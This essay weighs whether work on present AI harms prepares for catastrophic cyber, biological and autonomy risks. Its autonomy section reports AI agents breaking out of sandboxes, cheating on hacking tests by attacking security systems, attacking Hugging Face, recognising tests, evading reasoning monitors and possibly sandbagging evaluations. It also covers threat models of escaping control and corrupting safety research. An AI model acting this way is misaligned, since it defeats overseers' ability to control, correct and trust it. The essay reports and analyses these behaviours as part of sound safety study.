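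Cyber defenders get constant practice. The number of software flaws disclosed each year has risen from about 6,500 to over 48,000 in a decade, according to Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Each flaw gives engineers a chance to practise finding, ranking and repairing weaknesses, and they can usually check within days whether a repair works. Mozilla has used successive Claude models all year to harden its Firefox browser, and says each round left fewer and subtler bugs. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform, and fixed a fault that let attackers impersonate other users.

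Nearly all of this practice involves one organisation at a time. A hospital that loses its computers to ransomware can send patients to the next hospital and call in specialists. If several hundred hospitals lost their computers on the same morning, neither option would be available, and restoring its own backups in a normal week does not teach a hospital how to cope with that.

### Biological weapons

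A biological attack requires a person to obtain materials, do delicate laboratory work and release the pathogen. A model can give advice, but it cannot supply manual skill or working equipment, so most attempts would probably fail. But if the pathogen is contagious, the attacker needs to succeed only once, because infected people would spread it. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but engineers can often patch the vulnerable software within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best.

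Developers have worried most about novices. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with a basic scientific education make a weapon. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the Oklahoma City bomber, Timothy McVeigh, as an example of such a person in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Developers also worry about experts using a model to create something new. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, both cover that case.

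Nobody can test the whole path, so evaluators test parts of it. The cheapest method is an exam. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on a set of hard virology questions, on which human experts averaged around 22%. It scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra but did worse than that model on two other exams, and SecureBio found no distinct step change in ability. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure what it knows, not what a member of the public could get from it.

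Other evaluators of the same model disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while two leading experts found it weak at thinking up threats. Thezvi suspects, but cannot prove, that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. If he is right, a flat score might mean that the danger has stopped growing or that the test no longer measures it. General biological ability is still growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models can now design new proteins without specialised biology software. Laboratory tests showed signs that proteins based on those designs attached to five different targets. The research did not test misuse.

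The best evidence on uplift comes from laboratory trials. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks with harmless materials, some with help from AI models and the others with only the internet. The main outcome was completing the whole series, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or drawback. A further analysis pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate included both no benefit and more than a doubling.

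The trial is reassuring about the mid-2025 models its participants used, but it does not show what a novice could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's own studies from 2025 were less reassuring. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. The findings are compatible because writing a plan is one step, and the trial counted people who completed every step. Together they suggest that models of that generation helped people more with planning than with lab work.

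Anthropic ran an exercise in which experts used Claude Mythos 5.2, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from the system card. In one scenario, about viruses that infect only bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Thezvi agrees, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have changed its decision.

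As in cyber, much of the protection comes from deciding who gets which answers. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for drug research released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that can show a legitimate scientific mission and control who uses it, and the model still refuses requests to make weapons.

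Other barriers lie outside the model, such as the screening that companies making DNA to order apply to the sequences customers request. SecureBio tests whether models will help people evade that screening. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for such help. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused all of them. Versions with the full public safeguards had already refused every request, so ordinary use might never have revealed the fault.

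The main difficulty in learning about biological risk from experience is that no AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties is known to have happened, and a short period without one is very weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of an attack is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p were 60%, three years would pass without an attack about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1% would take about 300 years without an attack, with no change in the models or the attackers during that time.

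Developers hear more about safeguards that block harmless requests than about safeguards that miss dangerous ones. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked will complain the same day, but a would-be attacker who gets a useful answer will not report it. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous version. It says the new safeguards are as strong as the old ones, but it can support that claim only with deliberate tests. Natural epidemics give hospitals and laboratories practice in detecting and treating disease, but they do not show whether a model's safeguards would stop a poisoner.

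### Autonomy

Autonomy risk does not require anyone to intend harm. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line) working on an ordinary task for a company may get past an obstacle in a way nobody approved. In the worst case, it then steals passwords, acquires computing power and copies itself to machines its developer does not know about. OpenAI's November system card, as thezvi quotes it, also describes how a model that helps with AI research could alter test results or mislead researchers about an experiment. The work would look normal and do no immediate damage, but the company might then build the safety measures for its next model on false findings.

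Acting without authorisation is different from escaping control. An agent acts without authorisation when it does something its operators have not allowed, such as using a password it happened to find. It has escaped control when its operators can no longer find it, stop it or cut off its access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without authorisation on a large scale, but OpenAI could still contain them. Breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, does not by itself count as escaping control, because the developer usually still owns the computers running the model and can switch them off. A model could commit thousands of small violations without coming close to escaping, while a single competent escape could be enough to cause a disaster.

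#### How task horizons work

The most common measure of what agents can do alone is the task horizon (or time horizon). Evaluators collect many tasks and find out how long each takes a human expert. Then they run a model on the tasks and estimate the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, often 50% or 80%. Task length means the expert's time, not the model's running time. In AISI's cyber tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

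A model with an 80% success rate on individual tasks would complete an operation of ten such tasks in a row only about one time in ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) if it had one try at each. Agents that can notice their mistakes and try again will do better.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, which means it grew to about 2.8 times its length each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI got a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software engineering.

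The direction of this trend is fairly certain, since leaving out any single model moves AISI's February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizon's current length is much less certain. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not tell where it would begin to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the others.

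Even a perfectly measured time horizon would cover only part of autonomy risk, because it measures how much a model can do without help, not whether the model will stay within its instructions. An agent that can work alone for a week may follow every instruction, while a much weaker one may delete a customer's files. Some evaluators test for abilities closer to those a model would need to escape human control. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests to detect whether models are gaining the ability to replicate themselves.

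#### Testing whether models stay within bounds

Developers test what models are inclined to do by giving them opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI set its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Anthropic used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

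These are large improvements if the models behave the same way outside the tests, which nobody can assume. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model could also hide its knowledge in a biology evaluation, but the problem is worse for autonomy because the tests are meant to measure honesty and obedience.

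GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. People disagree about where to draw such lines. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Thezvi argues from this estimate that Anthropic was wrong to decide that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger one of its autonomy thresholds. However, METR's estimate was for a somewhat different internal model.

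Autonomy risks can arise without a malicious customer, in which case screening customers does not help, so safeguards have to contain the model itself, starting in training. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes on isolated virtual machines. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and it monitors all internal model use that involves tools. OpenAI relies most on these barriers during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and relies more on the model's good behaviour after release.

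Developers had hardly any real incidents to learn from until the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI based the cheating test it gives later models on one of these, the Hugging Face attack. But all the experience so far concerns agents that developers eventually noticed and stopped. An agent that concealed its actions well would not appear in the record, and no developer has had to recover a model that actually escaped its control.

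### What today's incidents can teach in each domain

These risks overlap. AISI believes that skill at cyberattacks increasingly appears as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model that can break into a well-defended company for a criminal has some of the skills it would need to break out of its developer's network. Better network security therefore helps against both, and experience with human hackers is partly useful against disobedient agents, though far less useful against a biological virus.

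Work on present harms is better preparation for catastrophic risks in some domains than in others. In cyber, defenders get constant practice from thousands of real attacks and repairs, which should teach them something about larger attacks, though it is uncertain how much. In biology, everyday incidents with chatbots provide almost no information about whether defences against a pandemic would hold, so governments and companies have to pay for laboratory trials, expert exercises and outside testing to find out. In autonomy, small failures now provide some evidence, but a few developers hold most of it, and it is still unclear how far it applies to a more capable model that hides what it is doing.

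| | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to catastrophe | A model finds and exploits flaws in many organisations or in vital infrastructure at once | A model helps people make and release a pathogen, which then spreads | An agent takes unauthorised actions, then escapes control or corrupts the research behind later models |
| Who would cause it | Criminals, states, or a model acting unasked | A novice with AI help, or an expert making something new | The AI system itself, with no human intending the harm |
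| Main measures | Hacking exercises and simulated networks | Exams, expert exercises and a few laboratory trials | Task horizons for ability, traps for behaviour |
| Main weakness of the measures | Few tests include active human defenders | Good answers may not lead to success in a laboratory | Models may recognise the test, and the longest tasks are too short |
| Main safeguards | Refusals, restricted access, fast repairs, backups | Refusals, restricted access, DNA screening, public health | Sandboxes, monitoring, training models to respect limits |
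| Feedback from present incidents | Constant, but mostly from attacks on one organisation at a time | Almost none on deliberate attacks; natural epidemics exercise the response | Some since 2026, all from agents that developers caught |

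## The case that work on present harms prepares for larger ones

Learning from incidents is one way that work on present harms might prepare people for a catastrophe. Advocates also say that present and catastrophic harms have the same causes, that present harms weaken the institutions a country needs in a crisis, and that ordinary defences also work against disasters. They often combine these arguments, but any one of them could be right while the others are wrong, and they support different kinds of work.

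### Shared causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and the risk of extinction have the same causes. Both were doctoral students who had helped draft the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and the most common complaint they heard was that it distracted people from the damage AI was already doing. They reply that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably behave as their designers intend, that competition pushes companies to release systems without enough safety checks, and that the people responsible rarely have to answer for the results.

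One of their examples is a health system that wanted to give extra care to the patients who needed it most. Its algorithm used the cost of each patient's past care as a proxy for need. Because of institutional racism, less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm tended to give them a lower priority than equally ill white patients, even though nobody had set out to discriminate.

In another of their examples, the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration relied on risk profiles created with AI to look for fraud. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, demanded large repayments and pushed them into poverty. The agency had replaced human judgement with AI to be more efficient, and the people most affected by such systems had little say in that decision.

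The hospital case resembles reward hacking because the designers chose a number to represent what they wanted, and it did not track that goal. But the hospital's software did what its designers had asked, and they could have corrected it by choosing a better measure of need. An agent that attacks its own grader has found a way to score well that its designers never considered, and it may attack a new grader too. Experiments are needed to determine whether fixes for simple failures also work on more capable models.

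The Dutch case is good evidence of weak accountability but not of competition, since a tax authority has no rivals. Brauner and Chan give a better example of competition, Microsoft's rushed release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users.

They expect the same pressures to become more dangerous as AI improves. They expect organisations to replace expensive workers with AI systems, cut back on testing and give the systems more freedom to act, until AI controls much of the economy and the armed forces. If designers still cannot make the systems behave as intended, people could lose power or die out. This is a plausible account of autonomy risk, but it explains much less about biological weapons. A model that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen is doing what its user wants, and the terrorist would still want to kill people if every AI company were careful.

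Repairing one kind of damage also does not necessarily prevent another with the same cause. Smoking causes both heart disease and lung cancer, but unblocking a smoker's arteries does nothing for the lungs. Compensating the Dutch families and correcting the hospital's formula were worth doing for the victims' sake, but neither would make an AI agent safer. Only work on the causes could do that, and someone concerned solely with catastrophe could do the same work.

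Brauner and Chan propose four interventions aimed at the causes, including more democratic oversight of computing power and data, so that governments could, for instance, monitor who is using large amounts of computing power and why. This oversight could help with cyber, biological and autonomy risks, because developers need a lot of computing power to train the most capable models. It would do little about models people have already downloaded. It would probably also miss software like the hospital's, which needs far less computing power, so it does more to address catastrophic risks than present harms.

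Of the four, independent audits are the most promising for both present and larger harms. Auditors have already uncovered bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think they could also catch AI systems that copy themselves or subvert human control. A legal right for auditors to inspect a model and report what they find would be valuable in every case, though testing for bias and testing for biological risks would still need different specialists.

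One proposal is to have humans oversee critical decisions and to avoid uses such as lethal autonomous weapons. This would have helped most in the Netherlands, where a caseworker with the time and authority to overrule a risk profile might have spared many families. It would also reduce autonomy risk wherever an institution is tempted to hand important decisions to AI. It would not stop criminals or terrorists, because a human already directs their attacks. It also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had given them a critical decision to make.

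Brauner and Chan want companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and transparent and on studying its social effects. They also want much more public money for researchers outside the industry. The effect on catastrophic risk depends on which work is funded, since even an excellent study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers could do nothing to reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

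This argument shows that some work is useful against both kinds of harm, but not that preparing for larger harms requires work on present ones, and Brauner and Chan do not claim that it does. They acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and conclude that common causes leave a lot of room for cooperation.

### Practice

Even when two harms have different causes, people who deal with one may learn how to deal with the other. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish between changing AI models and adapting to them. A company changes a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by restricting who may use it. A society adapts by changing something else so that the same model does less damage.

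They observe that efforts to deal with less capable AI already rely heavily on adaptation, while efforts to deal with advanced AI mostly try to change the models. People who work on present harms therefore have more experience with adaptation, which people working on advanced AI will soon need. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, more people can build a dangerous model, and governments cannot monitor them all.

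Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. People identify a risk and work out how it would cause harm. They then look for possible responses and compare them. They put the best ones into practice, measure the results and start again. Some responses help society avoid a harmful use of AI by making that use harder or more costly. Others defend against it so that it does less initial harm, and others remedy the consequences.

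They apply this scheme to election manipulation, which people can already attempt with today's models, and to a terrorist attack on vital infrastructure such as a power grid.

| | Forged election videos | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | Somebody uses AI to impersonate a candidate | A terrorist group uses AI to break into the grid's computers |
| Avoid | Make election interference a crime; require social media users to prove they are human | Agree with other countries to track and prosecute attackers; detect intruders earlier |
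| Initial harm | Voters believe something false | The power goes off |
| Defend | Warn the public; record where videos come from; detect forgeries | Use AI to find and repair flaws; share information about attacks |
| Wider impact | The result no longer reflects what voters want, and trust in elections falls | People die, and the economy suffers |
| Remedy | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, hold the election again | Give hospitals backup power; rehearse restarting the grid; compensate victims |

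It is easier to measure how well a country handles forged election videos than how well it would handle a national blackout. After an election, officials can find out how many people saw a forged video, how quickly platforms labelled it and whether the labels changed anyone's mind. They can then do better at the next election. Even rerunning an election, the most drastic remedy, has precedents in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. Grid operators can hold drills and study smaller attacks, such as those that cut off power in Ukrainian cities, but they cannot measure how a whole country would cope with weeks without power unless it happens.

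Officials could reuse mainly the staff and systems that run the cycle. To deal with forged videos, a government needs staff who understand AI models, a way for people to report incidents, and contacts at the companies involved. All of these would also help during an attack on the power grid, but restarting a power station takes expertise that an electoral commission doesn't have.

The cycle also takes time. Society took decades to bring in measures against smoking after its dangers were widely known. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may become permanent before anyone can intervene. Years of dealing with reversible harms could even teach officials the bad habit of waiting for something to go wrong and then correcting it. The record of industry and public health can show whether organisations that handle small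 failures well also handle disasters well.

Practice is useful and may be necessary for some tasks, because an emergency plan that nobody has tried will probably fail in places. But the practice does not have to come from harms caused by AI. A grid operator can learn a good deal about restoring power from an ordinary storm.

### Weakened institutions

Present harms might also leave a country less able to cope with the next crisis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be able to destroy humanity's future by itself, but it makes such a disaster more likely or reduces people's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war, but it could push governments to build or use weapons of mass destruction.

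Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's most convincing example concerns pandemics. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold users' attention, and these are often angry or misleading. Some users come to distrust the health authorities and refuse to quarantine, wear masks or get vaccinated during an epidemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to false claims about vaccines that spread online during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the same distrust would help an engineered virus to spread. They describe a similar effect in politics, where polarised voters elect representatives who refuse to compromise and so cannot pass laws against catastrophic risks.

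Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an engineered outbreak is 1 in 100 each year and the chance that a country fails to contain it is 1 in 10. The yearly chance of an uncontained epidemic is then 1 in 1,000. If distrust raises the chance of failure to 1 in 5, that risk doubles to 1 in 500. Restoring trust would then reduce the risk as much as a biosecurity programme that halved the number of outbreaks.

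However, nobody knows the real numbers, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any comparison of the size of their risk factors speculative. People also distrusted vaccines and politicians long before social media, so even a perfect recommendation algorithm might restore only a little of the missing trust.

Their own analysis also suggests that much of the work on present harms would do little about the existential risks they identify. They consider tension between states the most important factor, affecting five of their six sources of existential risk, and making loan software fairer does not reduce that tension. They also did not regard cybersecurity as a primary risk factor, and expected cybersecurity problems to matter mainly by worsening relations between states. They were writing in 2022, before any AI model could take over a test network by itself.

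Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe. She contrasts this accumulative path with a decisive one, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

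To illustrate the second path, she imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, criminals control vast networks of hijacked household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot, and governments cannot restore order because nobody knows what to believe. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while every country is too busy with its own emergency to organise a common response.

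An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but not that the world could not recover from one. Connections between countries also let less affected countries send help.

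Her scenario also depends on a cyberattack across three continents, which a specialised cyber programme would try to prevent. If it succeeded, the collapse would not happen then. Kasirzadeh could answer that such a fragile society would soon collapse from some other shock. If she is right, repairing institutions is necessary, because guarding against one trigger after another would only postpone the collapse.

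This is the strongest argument for necessity so far, but it covers only the harms that weaken society as a whole, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. It also depends on a threshold that nobody can yet locate. Her list of unsolved research problems includes detecting such thresholds and calculating how smaller risks combine. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. That may be fair, given how little anyone can measure about either, but it does not make the accumulative path likely.

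Kasirzadeh supports preparing for both decisive catastrophes and accumulating harms. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

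A narrower claim, that trust is necessary for some defences, does not depend on her hypothesis. These defences fail if the public will not cooperate. A vaccine, for example, cannot stop an epidemic if most people refuse it. But an engineer can repair a flaw in a power company's software whether or not the customers trust the government.

### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that AI could do serious damage to society as a whole, though they think it is unlikely to be existential. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as an amplifier of existing instabilities. On this view, the best preparation is to strengthen the systems an attacker would target, and most of that work is ordinary cybersecurity and public health.

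They doubt that developers can make a model safe from misuse, because a task may be harmless or harmful depending on facts the model does not have. Somebody who asks for a persuasive email may be advertising shoes or trying to steal a password. The fraud only becomes visible when the attacker combines the email with a list of targets and a false login page. Companies therefore rely on email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. They developed these defences over decades against human fraudsters, and the defences still work when an AI model writes the email.

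Kapoor and Narayanan find further support in the history of computer security. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they recall that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and improving how they distributed fixes, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Some of the automatic tools found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders still gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

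They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to get similar help from AI now. They accept that restricting the newest models may be useful briefly, but argue that openly available models will catch up within months, as the UK AI Security Institute's estimates for cyber ability also suggest.

Defences against respiratory disease are the clearest example of measures that work whatever the source of the harm. *AI Could Break Things*, an essay on the trade-offs in AI policy, recommends better ventilation and air filters in public places, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, waste water monitoring, and spare factory capacity for tests and vaccines. A filter removes a virus from the air whether it came from a bat or a laboratory. These measures would save people from flu and Covid-19 even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan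 add measures more specific to weapons, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

Those who make this case agree with much of what advocates of a separate programme say about funding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long-standing complaint that governments invest far too little in protection against disasters such as pandemics, and they would welcome it if fear of AI made this work more urgent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The two sides disagree about what to fund. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be highly counterproductive to relabel existing dangers as AI risks and prioritise measures aimed specifically at AI.

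They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government is bad at all three. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company with a single order, and the company bears the cost. This explains the neglect well, but it also shows a practical weakness in the resilience strategy, which depends on governments doing what they have failed to do for years.

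In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose four groups of policies. The first protects the foundations of society, including a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds expertise in government, research on risks and openness about AI systems. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who adopt AI. They believe all of these will help however AI develops. They acknowledge that the fourth group, which includes the open release of models, may help if AI remains a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

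The argument is weakest on autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the defences against human attackers will also protect against AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. They classify a catastrophe of that kind as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the question, but if the results had been worse, astronomers would have needed a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor support more research on AI risks, so the comparison fits their advice, but it gives no reason to delay specialised preparation until that research is finished.

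Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to notice dangerous behaviour in low-stakes settings and redesign the system before giving it more responsibility. OpenAI's agents did misbehave during evaluation, but they attacked another company in the process. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that controlling a system is enough if it does not share its developers' aims, and disputes giving speculative risks a low priority. *AI Could Break Things*, which otherwise shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, treats loss of control as a possibly new problem that researchers do not yet understand.

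The case that work on present harms is necessary is much stronger in cyber and biology. Restrictions on access cannot protect a hospital from a model that anybody can download, and once a contagious virus is spreading, only public health measures can contain it. A country without cyber defences and public health capacity is badly prepared, however closely it supervises its AI companies, though even these may not be enough in a very large attack.

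But most of this work is not aimed at harms that AI already causes. Some of it overlaps, since stronger hospital networks would reduce the damage from today's AI-assisted ransomware and a healthy press would make deepfakes less effective. Yet a government could install air filters in every school and secure every hospital without fixing the software that wrongly accuses families of fraud.

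## The case that one kind of work crowds out the other

Work on present harms can reduce catastrophic risk a little and still leave a company worse prepared, because the people doing it might have reduced that risk more in other jobs. Suppose a company hires ten engineers to fight deepfakes, and each reduces catastrophic risk a tenth as much as an engineer on its cyber team would. If the company pays them out of its marketing budget, it gains the equivalent of one cyber engineer. But if three of the ten would otherwise have joined the cyber team, it has a net loss of two. With these invented numbers, the new team improves preparation only if fewer than one in ten of its members would have joined the cyber team.

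People who fear crowding out therefore need to show that money and time are limited and that work on present harms takes them from preparing for catastrophes, rather than from other uses such as marketing or road building.

### Staff and money

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, mostly doubt that the two kinds of work compete, but accept that some trade-offs may exist. A developer who cares about present harms may want to remove biased and abusive material from its training data, while one who fears extinction may think this achieves nothing. Engineers who do this work have less time for other work.

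The two kinds of work compete most for people who could do either. A machine-learning researcher studying catastrophic risks might otherwise be auditing loan software, but a virologist who checks a model's advice on pathogens would not. Both kinds of work also need computing power and the attention of the same few executives.

Money may be less scarce. In *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and to spend some of that wealth on politics. These employees disagree about what to fund. Some think mass job losses should be the central priority, while others regard social and economic policy as "a dire mistake and distraction from technical safety issues".

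Enough new money could let both kinds of work grow, but skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money for the next year or two. Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, and says new ones need time to build a reputation and recruit trusted staff.

### Bargaining in Congress

Legislators can deal with only so many AI bills, and those who want new rules have limited concessions to offer in return. American AI companies most want preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Congress can trade this concession only once, and in June 2026 two groups of politicians were trying to trade it for different things.

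Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led one group and released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. The draft would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Leicht says that in return it would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier models into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and fund the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

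A week later, the White House and Republican senators were discussing another bargain. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that they wanted to pair preemption with laws on children's online safety and deepfakes. If the companies got preemption through that deal, they would have less reason to accept federal rules on catastrophic risks.

The child-safety deal would compete seriously with Obernolte and Trahan's only if it also overrode state laws on developing AI models. The office of Marsha Blackburn, the senator who reportedly led the talks, described narrower preemption that would displace only state laws on the same subjects as the federal package. The companies would then still want relief from state laws on developing AI models, which Obernolte and Trahan could still offer them.

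### Easy measures and false reassurance

A government under pressure to "do something about AI" may choose whatever is easiest to pass and explain. Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that many policies would satisfy the public's wish for regulation without doing much about the most serious dangers.

Leicht contrasts AI with road safety. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, and everyone can tell from the number of road deaths whether they are succeeding. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a policy has prevented. Some apparent successes may even be harmful. He thinks it could be counterproductive for a developer to stop releasing its most advanced models if it goes on using them internally.

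Work on present harms usually produces results that officials can count. A minister can announce that platforms removed a million fake images last year, and voters may conclude that the government has AI under control. Similarly, a chatbot that never insults anyone may seem safe, but its politeness is no evidence that it would stay inside a sandbox or refuse to help someone make a poison. Some safety advocates fear that fixing such visible faults one by one will only make it easier for companies to keep building more powerful models.

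*How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* uses the term "safety washing" for performative, low-effort gestures toward safety. Companies can do this with work on catastrophic risks too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a fear that AI labs could use safety advocates' work as cover while continuing at full speed. A report on biological testing that leaves out the hard cases would give as much false reassurance as a polite chatbot. The remedy in both cases is to state precisely what a measure covers, and dropping work on present harms would not make those statements any more precise.

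### Broad and narrow coalitions

Campaigners who fear extinction from AI have few supporters. When they marched in San Francisco in March 2026 against the AI race, they drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. By then much larger groups were angry about job losses, data centres and harm to children, and the campaigners had to decide whether to join them.

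Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety advocates alone will never match the industry's money and influence, so they need allies who can bring votes and people. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, agrees that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

Others had already begun to build such alliances. Earlier that month, Steve Bannon had joined progressives, trade unions and faith groups in a declaration of 34 principles. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes the declaration as a pushback against reckless deployment of AI. In Britain, PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, planned a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on current harms. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, found the other organisers sincere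 and easy to work with. But he observed that people in AI safety who like the idea of a broad coalition often have misgivings once they meet allies who do not emphasise existential risk.

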